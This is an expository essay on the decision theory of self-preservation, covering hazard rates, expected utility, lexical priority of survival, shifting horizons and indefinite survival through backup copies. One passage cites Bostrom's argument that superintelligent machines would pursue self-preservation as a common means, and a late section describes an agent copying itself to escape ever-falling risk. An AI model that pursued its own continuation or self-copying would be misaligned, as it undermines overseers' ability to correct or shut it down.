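# Satiation and self-preservation: should an agent pursue ever-higher chances of survival?

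## What would it mean for the wish to survive to be satiated?

Self-preservation is an agent's disposition to act so that it continues to exist. In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among options based on what it wants and what it expects to happen. It is usually a person, but a company or a computer program may qualify. Almost any agent could always be a little safer. Someone who already wears a seat belt could drive less, and someone who has given up driving could move closer to a hospital. Each step lowers the risk of death without removing it. When, if ever, should the agent stop trying to make itself safer?

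People don't always pursue higher chances of survival. *Why you must maximize expected utility*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the examples of a driver who goes an extra mile to save $10 and a person who doesn't call a doctor after every sneeze. Both accept a slightly higher chance of dying to save money. One reader objected that hardly anybody knows the accident risk of an extra mile, so the drive may reflect habit and feeling more than any weighing of risks. Even if the driver did weigh the risk, we can't tell from her choice whether she had all the safety she wanted or wanted more but didn't think it was worth $10. Having all she wanted would be what economists call satiation, the point beyond which more of a good adds no value.

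### Measuring survival

An agent's survival probability is the chance that it still exists at a stated future time, called the horizon. The probability means little without a horizon because it can vary widely with the one chosen. At the 2023 death rates in the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, a 30-year-old American man has an 81% chance of reaching 65, a 20% chance of reaching 90 and a 1% chance of reaching 100.

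The hazard rate is the chance of dying in the next period, given survival until then. For the man of 30 it is 0.002085 for the coming year, or about 1 in 480. Hazard rates and survival probabilities fit together by multiplication, as Rodríguez, in *Discrete Time Models*, explains: to be alive after three years one must get through the first, then the second having got through the first, then the third. If h₁ is the hazard rate in the first year, h₂ in the second and so on, the chance S(t) of surviving t years is

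S(t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ).

An agent with a steady 1% annual hazard rate has a 90.4% chance of lasting ten years and a 36.6% chance of lasting a hundred. Halving the hazard rate raises those chances to 95.1% and 60.6%, so the same precaution improves the chance of lasting a century much more than the chance of lasting a decade.

Expected lifespan is the average remaining length of life, with each possible length weighted by its probability. At a constant hazard rate h, it is roughly 1/h, which Rodríguez derives in *Survival Models* from the area under the survival curve. Dickinson (2007), in *If You Never Aged, How Long Would You Live?*, applied the rule to accidents. A nine-year-old child had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident in a given year, so people who never aged or fell ill, and who stayed as safe as that, would live 10,000 years on average. About 37%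 of them would live longer than that. The median, the age by which half have died, is lower. The economist Bryan Caplan, answering a reader at Econlib (2009), calculated it by solving (1 − h)ˣ = 0.5 for x. With Dickinson's figure for the child, the median is about 6,930 years.

The 1/h rule assumes an agent that doesn't wear out, so that its hazard rate stays constant, but human hazard rates rise as adults age. For the 30-year-old American man, the rule gives about 480 more years of life. The life table gives 47.5, because his hazard rate climbs to 3.4% by age 75 and 16% by 90.

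### Putting a value on a life

None of these quantities measures how much an agent wants to survive. Decision theorists represent that with utility, a number for how strongly an agent wants an outcome. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Fair innings?*, a paper on how governments should value reductions in risk, applies this calculation to whole lives, treating each lifespan a person might have as a possible outcome.

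The numbers come from choices between gambles. Suppose a woman gives immediate death a utility of 0 and a hundred more years a utility of 1. Suppose she is also indifferent between thirty years for certain and a coin toss between the hundred years and death. Then thirty years has a utility of 0.5 for her. *Defining Utility as a Measure of Preference Under Uncertainty*, a paper on cancer trials, defines its utilities by the same kind of indifference. Whether a rational agent must have preferences that fit such numbers depends on a set of axioms, some of which philosophers dispute.

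An agent's utility need not depend on how long it lives. *Why MEU?*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, puts no limits on what an agent may care about, so comfort, fairness or a finished piece of work can count alongside length of life. Utility may also be bounded, meaning it never exceeds some finite ceiling, however good the outcome. An agent with bounded utility over lifespans could prefer a million years of life to a thousand and still consider the difference tiny.

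### Alive at a date, a long life, a good life

"Trying to survive" can mean three things. An agent may want the highest chance of being alive at some future time, the longest expected lifespan, or the life with the highest expected utility. An agent that always picks the option with the highest survival probability, whatever else it must give up, is a survival maximiser. The three goals often lead to the same action, since avoiding being hit by a car helps with all of them, but they can also lead to very different ones.

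Suppose an agent must choose between two options. Option A gives it a 99% chance of living exactly ten more years, and option B gives it a 90% chance of living exactly a hundred more. Otherwise, the agent dies immediately.

| Measure | Option A | Option B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being alive in year nine | 99% | 90% | A |
| Chance of being alive in year fifty | 0% | 90% | B |
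| Expected lifespan | 9.9 years | 90 years | B |
| Expected utility, if each of the first ten years is worth 1 and later years nothing | 9.9 | 9.0 | A |

An agent that maximises its chance of survival can't choose between A and B until someone fixes the horizon, the date it should try to survive to. It will choose A if the horizon is year nine and B if it is year fifty. Maximising expected lifespan requires no horizon, and B's expected lifespan is about nine times A's. But someone who places no value on any year after the tenth will choose A without miscalculating, because B adds ninety years she doesn't value and gives her a worse chance of the ten she wants.

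She doesn't have to be so extreme. If immediate death has a utility of 0, A has the higher expected utility whenever 0.99 times the utility of ten years exceeds 0.90 times the utility of a hundred, which is true when years eleven to a hundred together add less than a tenth of what the first ten are worth. Most people would presumably value those later years far more, but the definition of expected utility doesn't require them to.

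Doctors and patients face milder versions of this choice. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer. Surgery might give these patients a longer life expectancy and a better chance of surviving five years than radiation would, but they could die in the operation. The patients were quite averse to the risk of immediate death. When the researchers combined these attitudes with the survival data, radiation appeared to be the better treatment for several of them.

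The measures can also give different results in clinical trials. *Analyzing differences between restricted mean survival time curves using pseudo-values* revisits a trial that compared two transplant regimes for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the blood. The more aggressive regime led to more deaths after the first year, but its survival curve crossed above the other at about 33 months. At 96 months, the difference in survival was 13% (p = 0.03). Average time alive up to that date differed by only 4.4 months, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). A patient who cared about being alive at eight years had a clearer reason to choose the aggressive regime than one who cared about total months alive.

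People's preferences between options don't depend only on expected lifespan. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions and Health Improvements* cites surveys in which members of the public preferred some ways of achieving a given gain in life expectancy over others.

The comparison of A and B left out the quality of the years. Health economists often model the value of a life in constant health as the utility of the health state multiplied by the utility of the duration, and *A QALY loss is a QALY loss is a QALY loss* uses this model. If every year counts equally and A's years are in full health, B remains better until its years fall below 11% of full quality. Someone who gives distant years less weight would switch to A at a higher quality level.

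### Enough, nearly enough, and too expensive

The woman who wants ten years and no more is satiated in length of life. Her utility rises each year up to the tenth and is flat afterwards. With diminishing returns, each further year still adds something, but less than the year before. Suppose a man gets half as much value from each pair of years as from the pair before it, so that the utility of t years is 1 − 2^(−t/2). His utility is bounded, since it never reaches 1, but he is never satiated. He still chooses A, which gives him an expected utility of 0.96, over B, which gives him 0.90. A man whose utility is the square root of his remaining years also has diminishing returns, but his utility is unbounded. He chooses B, which gives him an expected utility of 9.0, over A, which gives him 3.1. So choosing A doesn't prove satiation, and diminishing returns alone don't determine which option a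 person will choose.

Diminishing returns don't require the later years to be any worse, either. *New findings from the time trade-off for income approach* points out that a person who discounts the future, giving distant years less weight simply because they are distant, will show the same curve. Diminishing returns are also different from a dislike of risk. *Why MEU?* makes this point about money: someone who loves gambling might value each extra pound less than the last, and someone who values every pound equally might still avoid a gamble. The same could hold for years of life.

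The driver who goes the extra mile for $10 may still want more safety but want the money more. One way to find out is to imagine offering her the extra safety without her having to give up any money, time or pleasure. If she is indifferent to the offer, she is satiated, but if she would gladly accept, she had only stopped because of what more safety required her to give up. Real precautions almost always require giving something up, so we can learn little from ordinary behaviour about whether someone is satiated or just wants something else more.

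Having enough length of life is also different from having a high enough chance of living. The two are easy to confuse because a single precaution usually increases both length and chance. Cutting a constant annual hazard rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles the expected lifespan, from about 100 years to about 200, and also raises the chance of lasting ten years. The woman who wants only ten years gains nothing from the added length, but she still has good reason to want a better chance of reaching year ten. If someone offered to raise option A from 99% to certainty, she would accept.

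Satiation in the chance of living would mean turning that offer down, or at least being indifferent to it. A person might say that 99% is good enough and that the last percentage point adds nothing, even if they give up nothing to get it. This attitude is harder to fit into the expected utility framework, which multiplies the utility of a life by its probability. Each percentage point of chance of the same life therefore adds the same amount, so going from 99% to 100% is worth as much as going from 50% to 51%. Someone who wants the life at all, and who ranks options by the expected utility of lifespans, can't be satiated in the chance of having it. A person who is satiated must rank options in some other way or care about something besides how long they live.

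### Survival as an end and as a means

Some people want to stay alive for its own sake. *What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick?* reviews surveys that ask how many years of life respondents would give up in exchange for better health. In one, by Kirsch and McGuire, respondents with a strong preference for staying alive "at all costs" were reluctant to give up any. They seem to want survival as an end in itself, though a parent who wants to see her children grow up could just as easily answer the same way.

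The parent wants to survive as a means to another aim, so how much she values survival depends on that aim. If her only aim is to raise a child who will be independent in twelve years, surviving longer than that adds nothing to her utility. If a relative could raise the child equally well, her own survival adds little to that aim even before then. And if protecting the child required it, the same aim would give her a reason to risk her life.

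Many aims need a living agent to pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow examines the thesis that a wide range of ends have common means, including self-preservation. Nick Bostrom used this thesis in 2014 to argue that superintelligent machines would by default be catastrophic. Gallow supposes that an agent's intrinsic desires, the things it wants for their own sake, are drawn at random, and asks what instrumental rationality would then favour. One result is a bias towards choices that leave less to chance. This bias is a tendency across many possible agents, so it doesn't tell us whether any particular agent's aims require it to stay alive, or for how long.

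A wish to survive can be impossible to satiate even when survival is only a means, and possible to satiate even when survival is an end. A man who wants to watch over an archive for as long as it lasts has no fixed date after which he would stop wanting to survive. Another man might want, for its own sake, to live to ninety, and not care about living longer. The two kinds of wish also differ in what has to continue. For the first man, it may be enough that someone with his knowledge and loyalties looks after the archive. The second man wants to be there himself, so whether he gets what he wants depends on what makes a later person the same person as him.

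## Is maximising the chance of survival a coherent goal?

Maximising the chance of survival can be a coherent goal even though almost nobody lives that way and most people would find it miserable. Decision theorists usually test coherence with a short list of axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made famous in the 1940s. *Lexicographic choice under uncertainty* (Blume et al.) states these axioms as rules about gambles. The order axiom requires the agent to be able to compare any two gambles and to have no circular preferences. The independence axiom requires that an agent that prefers gamble p to gamble q still does so when each is mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportions. The continuity axiom requires that a better prize can outweigh a small enough chance of the worst outcome. An agent that satisfies all three behaves as if it were maximising expected utility.

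### One if alive, zero if dead

Fix a horizon, say thirty years from today. Give a utility of 1 to every outcome in which the agent is alive on that date and a utility of 0 to every outcome in which it is dead. If an option gives it a survival probability of p, the option's expected utility is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

If survival has utility 1 and death has utility 0, expected utility equals the probability of survival, so an agent that maximises its chance of survival satisfies all of the axioms of expected utility theory. Utilities of 70 and 20 would produce the same choices. *Expected utility and mathematical expectation* makes the general point that in the statistician Leonard Savage's theory, an agent's preferences determine its utilities only up to the choice of a zero and a unit. The theory also derives probabilities from the agent's preferences, so a survival maximiser can use its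 own estimates of risk if nobody knows the true risks.

This utility function is bounded, since no outcome is worth more than 1. The agent still never has enough safety, because until the date arrives it has only a chance of the outcome it wants. Cutting its risk of death from 10% to 1% adds 0.09 to its expected utility, cutting it from 1% to 0.1% adds 0.009, and the next tenfold cut adds 0.0009. The gains shrink because there is less risk left to remove, but they never reach zero unless the survival probability reaches 1. The agent would pay everything it owned for any of these gains, provided that being poor didn't make it less likely to survive.

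The function assigns the same utility to being alive in a prison cell as to being alive in a palace, and it ranks dying the day after the horizon no lower than living for another century. These are reasons to doubt that anybody wants only to survive until the horizon. Such preferences are still consistent, because the axioms restrict only how an agent's preferences fit together, not what it should prefer.

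### When no option is the safest

Even an agent with coherent preferences can face a choice without a best option. Suppose it can name any positive whole number n, and it will then survive with probability 1 − 1/n. Naming 10 gives it a 90% chance of survival, and naming 1,000 gives it 99.9%. Whatever number it names, the next one up would have been safer. The agent can compare any two of these options, so it breaks no axiom, but it can't pick the one with the highest survival probability because there isn't one.

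Philosophers disagree about what rationality requires in cases like this. On one view, the agent is in a dilemma and will act irrationally whatever it does, since it will always have passed over something better. On another, rationality can't require the impossible, so the agent may name any sufficiently large number, which amounts to settling for enough survival. The second view seems more useful, because a criticism that applies to every choice can't help anyone choose. On both views, a million is a better answer than 2, and it would be foolish for the agent to keep thinking of larger numbers until it died without answering.

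This problem is much less serious than it might have been because the utility function is bounded. An agent that names a million gives up at most a one-in-a-million chance of survival compared with any other answer. If the prizes grew without limit, there could always be another option that was enormously better.

In practice, extra safety takes time to arrange, and an agent can die in the meantime. Suppose that option n takes n days to set up and that each of those days carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. A larger n makes the option itself safer but the preparation riskier. The best choice is about n = 1,000, which gives the agent a 99.8% chance of surviving both. So the puzzle arises only if the agent can keep increasing its safety without taking any added risk to do so.

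### From survival to expected utility

The 1/0 example assumed expected-utility theory and supplied a utility function. *Self-preservation as a foundation of rational behavior under risk* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1986) instead starts with an agent that wants to survive and derives expected utility from that. *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001) summarises the model. The agent chooses a gamble in each of several periods and dies if its wealth ever falls to zero or below. It wants the highest possible chance of being alive at the end.

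Let u(x) be the agent's chance of surviving to the horizon if it has resources x and makes the best choices it can from then on. Suppose a lottery gives it x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂, and so on. To survive by way of x₁, it must first receive x₁ and then survive with it, and the chance of both is p₁ × u(x₁). The agent can receive only one of the amounts, so these ways of surviving exclude one another and their chances add up:

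chance of survival = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

This is the formula for expected utility, with the chance of surviving on each amount in place of that amount's utility. The formula follows from probability theory, and the agent only has to prefer a higher chance of survival to a lower one, so we don't need to assume the independence axiom.

The agent can work out u by reasoning backwards from the last period. Suppose it has one more day to get through. Tomorrow it has a 20% chance of falling ill. It must pay 1 coin for food if it is well, or 3 coins for food and medicine if it is ill, and it dies if it has no coins left afterwards. With 1 coin it will certainly die, with 2 or 3 it has an 80% chance of surviving, and with 4 it is safe. Today it has 2 coins, and somebody offers it a bet that will leave it with either 4 coins or 1, with equal probability. It turns the bet down, because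 keeping its coins gives it an 80% chance of survival and betting gives it 50%.

If the chance of illness rises to 60%, keeping 2 coins gives the agent only a 40% chance of survival, while the bet still gives it 50%. It should now bet, even though its wish to survive hasn't changed. As Robson points out, the value the agent puts on wealth in this model partly reflects the gambles it faces, so we can't read its u as a fixed taste for money or risk.

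### Why a survival maximiser may gamble

A survival maximiser is cautious about dying, but it may take big risks with food or money. Suppose an agent needs 100 units of food to get through the winter and will starve with less. It can have 60 units for certain, or a 50% chance of 120 units and otherwise nothing. Both options provide 60 units on average. It will starve if it takes the sure 60 units, so it should take the gamble. It should do the same if the chance of 120 units falls to 10%, even though the gamble then provides only 12 units on average.

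Given different options, the same agent refuses gambles that look very attractive. It would take a guaranteed 100 units over a 99% chance of a million, because it has no use for more than 100 and the gamble carries a 1% risk of starvation.

Few real thresholds are so sharp. Suppose instead that the agent's chance of surviving the winter is zero with no food, 10% with 60 units, 90% with 100, 94% with 120 and 97% with 140. The chance of survival then follows a roughly S-shaped curve, rising steeply with food and then flattening. The agent still seeks risk when it has too little food. It prefers an even chance of 120 units or nothing, which gives it a 47% chance of survival, to a sure 60 units, which gives it 10%. But it avoids risk when it has plenty, preferring a sure 120 units (94%) to an even chance of 100 or 140 (93.5%).

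*An evolutionary perspective on goal seeking and S-shaped utility* (2001) describes a similar pattern in a model of natural selection in which agents maximise their chance of passing a target level. When two options offer the same chance, the agents choose between them with an S-shaped utility function, taking risks below the target and avoiding them above it.

So the shape of u explains attitudes to risk that economists would otherwise have to treat as matters of taste. But the explanation applies only to an agent that cares about nothing except survival, and most people want money for many other reasons. It also assumes that the agent treats a lottery over food, followed by a winter it may not survive, as a single lottery over life and death. Economists call this the reduction of compound lotteries. *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom* (Segal 1990) cites evidence that people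 don't always make decisions this way. A person who hates waiting for bad news might treat the two stages separately, though an agent that wants only the highest total chance of survival has no reason to.

### The longest expected life

An agent could try to live as long as possible instead of trying to reach a particular date. Acharya and Balvers (2001), in *Optimal Lifetime Utility When Time Preference Depends on Survival Probabilities*, assume that maximising expected lifespan is a person's only goal. In their model, consumption affects a person's hazard rate, so each consumption plan has an expected lifespan, which they use as the plan's utility.

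Expected utility again follows from a fact about probability. Suppose a person doesn't know whether the coming years will be good or bad for harvests, and each is equally likely. Under one plan, she would live 40 more years on average in good conditions and 20 in bad ones, so her expected lifespan is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 20 = 30 more years. An overall average always equals the averages within each possibility, weighted by probability and added together, so she ranks uncertain plans by their expected utility. Acharya and Balvers acknowledge that their choice of goal already contains the assumptions needed for expected utility, including independence.

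When an agent should take a precaution can depend on which of the two goals it has. Suppose it has a 10% hazard rate in each of the next three years and can cut it to 5% in one of them. If it wants only to be alive at the end of year three, it can pick any year, because its chance of survival is 77% in each case (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9). But if it wants to live as long as possible, it should pick the first year, because a precaution that saves its life in year one also gives it a chance at years two and three. The chances of being alive at the end of each year sum to 2.57 if it takes the precaution in year one and to 2.48 if it waits until year three.

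A person who maximises expected lifespan will therefore look impatient. Food next year can protect her only if she is alive to eat it, and saving her life next year gains her fewer years than saving it now. Acharya and Balvers show that if consumption protects health equally well at every age, her discount rate is one divided by her expected remaining lifespan. They suggest that the average hunter-gatherer who lived through early childhood may have had about 30 or 35 years left, which implies a discount rate of about 3% a year, though they warn against taking this figure too seriously. Their result still shows that someone could prefer things sooner without disliking waiting itself.

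An agent can also combine its chances of surviving to different dates by giving later dates less weight. *Economic Survival Under Uncertainty* (1986), a talk about investment, considers an agent that must pay out a constant sum from its capital and fails when the capital reaches zero. The agent aims to maximise the expected discounted time until it fails. At a discount rate of 5% a year, even an agent that never failed would total only 20 discounted years, so its utility is bounded, but every extra day of survival still adds to it.

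### Breaking expected utility over money in order to survive

A survival maximiser will not always obey expected-utility theory when it chooses between sums of money, even though Karni and Schmeidler's formula seems to imply that it will. A famous puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais shows why it can depart from the theory. Allais asked people to choose between options like C and D below, and then between options like E and F.

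- C: $1 million for certain.
- D: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- E: an 11% chance of $1 million and otherwise nothing.
- F: a 10% chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing.

Many people choose C over D and F over E, but no utility function over money can produce both choices. If u(0), u(1) and u(5) are the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million, preferring C to D requires 0.11 × u(1) to be greater than 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0). Preferring F to E requires 0.11 × u(1) to be less than that sum. Robson reports that the same pattern occurs in experiments on animals and calls it a puzzle that evolutionary theorists don't seem to have addressed.

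However, a person can make exactly these choices because she wants to survive. Suppose a woman is seriously ill and must decide today whether to commit to a treatment that costs $1 million, but the lottery doesn't pay out until next week. If she commits, she gives up her place in a free programme. She then has a 95% chance of living if she can pay, and will die if she can't. If she doesn't commit, she stays in the free programme, where her chance of living is 20% with no extra money, 50% with $1 million to spend on care and 90% with $5 million.

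| Option | Chance of survival if she commits | Chance of survival if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| C | 95% | 50% |
| D | 94.05% | 53.7% |
| E | 10.45% | 23.3% |
| F | 9.5% | 27% |

She should choose C over D and commit to the treatment, which gives her a 95% chance of living. She should choose F over E and stay in the free programme, which gives her a 27% chance of living. These choices violate expected-utility theory over money, but they give her the highest chance of survival in each case.

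Karni and Schmeidler's formula works only if each amount of money gives a single chance of survival, whatever else the lottery might have paid. But $1 million gives this woman a 95% chance if she was sure enough of getting it to commit in advance, and 50% if she wasn't. Acharya and Balvers defend independence on the ground that outcomes which never happen have no survival value. That is true once the lottery has paid out, but before then she has to prepare for outcomes that may never happen, and her preparations affect how useful the money will be.

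This doesn't explain why people make the same choices in economics experiments, where no one risks losing a place in a treatment programme. Perhaps people carry over habits from situations where being able to plan mattered, but the example gives no evidence of that. It does show that we can't call someone incoherent just because her choices over money break the axioms, since her preferences over life and death may satisfy all of them.

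### Survival first, everything else second

A survival maximiser with the 1/0 function doesn't care whether it is rich or poor, comfortable or in pain, except where these affect its chance of survival. One way to make it more human is to let it want other things but give survival lexical priority. It would then compare two options by their survival probabilities, and consider comfort, money or friendship only if those probabilities were exactly equal. The name comes from the way words are ordered in a dictionary, by their first letter, and by their second only when the first letters are the same.

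Adding these other goods makes the agent violate the continuity axiom. The agent prefers being alive with an extra $10 to being alive without it, and prefers either to being dead. Continuity requires it to accept some small enough chance of death, perhaps one in a trillion or far less, in exchange for the $10. An agent that gives survival lexical priority refuses any such trade, however small the chance. The cruder agent with the 1/0 function satisfies the axiom because it is indifferent between being alive with the $10 and being alive without it.

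The usual argument for continuity is that we all accept tiny risks of death for small gains, such as when we drive an extra mile to save $10 or cross a road to buy ice cream. Someone who gave survival lexical priority would never do this if staying at home were even slightly safer. The argument is strong evidence that people don't give survival lexical priority, but weaker evidence that doing so would be irrational. The driving example is imperfect evidence even about people, since the driver could spend the $10 on a smoke alarm and end up safer. The ice cream is a better example because it's hard to see how buying it could save anyone's life.

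Someone can satisfy continuity and still put a very high value on survival. Suppose being dead has a utility of 0, being alive 1, and being alive with some treat 1.000001. The person will accept a risk of death of just under one in a million for the treat and refuse any greater risk. Making the treat less valuable lowers the acceptable risk, but it stays above zero as long as the treat is worth something. Giving survival lexical priority is therefore different in kind from valuing it very highly.

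The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that an agent that rejects continuity need not be incoherent. If it satisfies order and independence, it can still have utilities, but each option may need a list of numbers instead of a single one. For our agent, the first number would be the option's survival probability and the second would be its expected amount of everything else. The agent compares the second numbers only when the first are tied. Its preferences never run in circles. Blume et al. note that von Neumann and Morgenstern had mentioned the idea of such utilities.

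Another reply is that continuity makes agents too indifferent to rare disasters. Chichilnisky (2000), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Choice Under Uncertainty with Catastrophic Risks*, proposed axioms that give such events more influence. Chichilnisky (2009), in *The topology of fear*, traced the problem to monotone continuity, a version of the axiom that the economist Kenneth Arrow used. She proved that an agent satisfies it if and only if the agent is "insensitive to rare events". This means that whenever the agent prefers one lottery to another, there is some probability so small that changing what happens in events rarer than that would not change its preference. For instance, an agent that prefers $1 million to nothing will still prefer the money when taking it adds a sufficiently small risk of death.

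Chichilnisky's alternative requires agents to respond to both rare and frequent events. She shows that they must combine ordinary expected utility with a term that is sensitive to extreme events, however improbable. When there are no catastrophes to consider, her agents make the same choices as ordinary expected-utility maximisers. She argues that this wider notion of rationality fits how people behave when they are afraid and can explain Allais's results.

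Her theory only partly supports lexical priority. Because she adds the two terms together, a large enough gain in ordinary expected utility can compensate for a worse result in a catastrophe, which lexical priority would forbid. And even if fear does make people respond strongly to rare disasters, that doesn't settle whether they should. Someone who refuses to fly because of a vivid fear of crashing, and drives a more dangerous route instead, makes herself less safe by responding to a rare event.

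Sinn (2003), in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, argues that natural selection puts survival lexically above growth, since a population that accepts a fixed risk of extinction in every generation will almost certainly die out, however fast it grows. He compares this population with a rival that has no risk of extinction. If both face some risk in every generation that never shrinks towards zero, both will almost certainly die out. No human being can live without risk, so his argument doesn't imply that an individual should refuse every small danger.

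A more practical problem with lexical priority is that the lower-ranked goods matter only when two options have exactly the same survival probability, which hardly ever happens. Tea and coffee have slightly different effects on the heart, and one chair is slightly nearer the fire exit. If an agent can always make itself a little safer, it will always have a reason to do that instead of anything it would enjoy. It might want music, friends and good food, but these wants would almost never affect what it did, so in practice it would behave like the survival maximiser that didn't want them at all.

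The obvious repair, ignoring very small differences in risk, can make the agent's preferences circular. Suppose the agent ignores any difference smaller than one in a million and is offered 2,000 small treats in turn, each of which adds a one-in-two-million risk of death. It will accept every treat, because each added risk is too small to count. By the end it has taken on a total risk of about one in a thousand, which is far above its threshold, so it would rather have had none of the treats than all of them. It prefers each step to the one before, but it also prefers the start to the finish, which violates the order axiom. The agent could avoid this by keeping a running total of the risks it takes, but then it must decide how much total risk the treats are worth, which is the kind of trade that lexical priority was supposed to rule out.

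### Alive tomorrow or alive next year

A survival maximiser can also do very badly if it keeps moving its horizon. Suppose a patient's only risk of death comes from a condition that has a 0.1% chance of killing her each day. Surgery would cure her, but it has a 5% chance of killing her now.

If she wants the best chance of being alive tomorrow, she should refuse the surgery, because refusing gives her a 99.9% chance and accepting gives her 95%. Tomorrow she will face the same choice and refuse again. If she refuses every day for a year, her chance of surviving the year is 0.999^365, or about 69%, whereas having the surgery on the first day would have given her 95%. Over ten years, refusing every day gives her about a 3% chance of survival, compared with 95% if she had the surgery at the start.

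The surgery gives her a better chance of survival if she looks at least 52 days ahead. Someone who always looks 30 days ahead will therefore refuse it forever, just like someone who looks one day ahead. Looking a year ahead solves the problem in this case, but not if the surgery carried a 35% risk of death. A patient who always looked exactly one year ahead would then refuse, because she would have a 65% chance of surviving the year with the surgery and a 69% chance without it. She would refuse again every day, even though the surgery would give her a far better chance of being alive in ten years.

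The problem arises when the horizon moves. If the patient's goal is to be alive on a fixed date, her chance today of reaching it is her chance of living until next week multiplied by her chance of reaching the date from there. So the plan that is best today for next week's choices will still be best when next week comes. Acharya and Balvers prove a similar result for people who maximise expected lifespan. But the patient who looks one day ahead has a different goal every morning. On Monday she wants to be alive on Tuesday, and on Tuesday she wants to be alive on Wednesday. Each choice is coherent on its own and achieves what she wants that day, so she never notices a mistake. Her choices look so bad only when we ask about next year, which she never considers.

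Fixing one date avoids this but has a strange consequence. Suppose the patient wants to be alive a year from now, and the surgery doesn't become available until 40 days before that date. Given that goal, she should refuse it, since she has a 96% chance of reaching the date without it. A day after that date, if she is alive, she will still have the illness but no goal that gives her a reason to have it cured.

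She might instead care about being alive on every future date. If she gives each date equal weight, she is maximising her expected lifespan. Whether surgery is worth the risk then depends on how long she would live without the illness. If old age would certainly kill her within 100 days, refusing surgery gives her slightly more time on average. If she would live for at least 103 days without the illness, she should have the surgery today.

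## Can an agent have a real chance of surviving forever?

An agent could aim to live forever rather than until a chosen date. It would give a utility of 1 to living forever and 0 to dying at any time.

If an agent faces a constant annual hazard rate h above zero, its chance of living forever is zero, because its chance of surviving n years is (1 − h)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. At a rate of 1%, it has a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. At one in a billion, it has a 37% chance of lasting a billion years but less than a 0.005% chance of lasting ten billion. So an agent that cares only about living forever is indifferent between all constant hazard rates above zero, even between one in a billion and 50% a year.

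Ord (2025) sketches a way to avoid this in *Evaluating the Infinite*. He uses infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. On his proposal, a coin has an infinitesimal chance of landing heads forever, and leaving out the first flip doubles that chance. An agent could then prefer a 1% hazard rate to a 2% one because it gives a higher chance of surviving forever.

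However, ranking constant hazard rates like this would make the agent reckless. It would accept a 99.9% risk of dying today to cut its annual hazard rate from 2% to 1%. The gamble gives it a better chance of being alive at every date more than about 680 years away, though by then its chance is only about one in a million either way.

### When the risks add up to a finite total

To have an ordinary, positive chance of living forever, an agent needs its hazard rate to keep falling fast enough. As long as no single hazard rate is 1, the chance is above zero if and only if the sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … is finite.

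If the sum is finite, then after some year the remaining hazard rates add up to less than a half. The chance of dying at some point in those remaining years can't exceed that total, so an agent that reaches them has a better than even chance of surviving them all. It has some chance of reaching them, because there are only finitely many earlier years and it has some chance of surviving each. If the sum is infinite, the agent will certainly die, because 1 − h is never greater than e^(−h), so the chance of surviving t years is at most e^(−(h₁ + … + hₜ)), which shrinks to zero as the sum grows.

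Suppose an agent's chance of dying, or hazard rate, is 1/2 in the first year, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third, and so on. Its chance of surviving n years is 1/(n + 1), so it will certainly die even though its hazard rate approaches zero. If the rates are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite and the agent has exactly a 50% chance of living forever.

Expected lifespan is a poor guide to whether an agent has a real chance of surviving forever, because it can be infinite even when the agent is certain to die. The agent with hazard rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on has an even chance of dying in its first year, but its expected lifespan is infinite because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit. Ord notes that uncertainty about the hazard rate can also make expected lifespan infinite. Someone might be sure that her hazard rate is constant and above zero, but think it equally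 likely to lie anywhere between zero and some upper limit. Her expected lifespan is then infinite, even though she will certainly die.

The same condition holds when time is continuous rather than divided into years. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a review of the statistics of extreme old age, explains that if the total hazard is finite, there is a positive chance of never dying. Statisticians sometimes call this chance the cure fraction.

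*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) measures the risk of an agent's whole future in "years at risk", the number of years at the first year's hazard rate that would carry the same total risk. If an agent has a 99% chance of surviving its first year and its hazard rate then falls by about 40% each year, its whole future carries as much risk as 2.5 years at the original rate. It therefore has about a 97.5% chance of living forever.

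### Surviving by making copies

An agent might make its hazard rate fall forever by copying itself. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) consider this approach in *Indefinite survival through backup copies* because they assume that no treatment or technology can make a single body perfectly safe. Suppose the agent keeps N copies in different places, each with an independent probability µ of perishing in any period, and the survivors quickly replace any copy that perishes. The agent dies only if all N copies perish in the same period, which has a probability of µ^N. This assumes that the agent survives as long as any copy does, which many people would deny.

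If µ is 10%, each extra copy makes the agent's hazard rate ten times smaller.

| Copies | Hazard rate per period | Chance of lasting 1,000 periods | Chance of lasting 1,000,000 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 36.8% | almost 0 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 90.5% | almost 0 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99.0% | 0.005% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 99.9% | 36.8% |

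No fixed number of copies gives the agent any chance of living forever, because its hazard rate would be constant. It has to keep adding copies. If it has one copy in the first period, two in the second, three in the third and so on, its chance of living forever is

0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999 × … ≈ 89%.

Nearly all the danger comes in the first period, when the agent has only one copy. If it starts with two copies and adds one each period, its chance of surviving forever rises to 98.9%, and if it starts with three, to 99.9%. Eubanks had described the same scheme four years earlier, using hard drives. Even if each drive has a 50% chance of failing every year, adding one drive a year gives the data a 28.9% chance of lasting forever.

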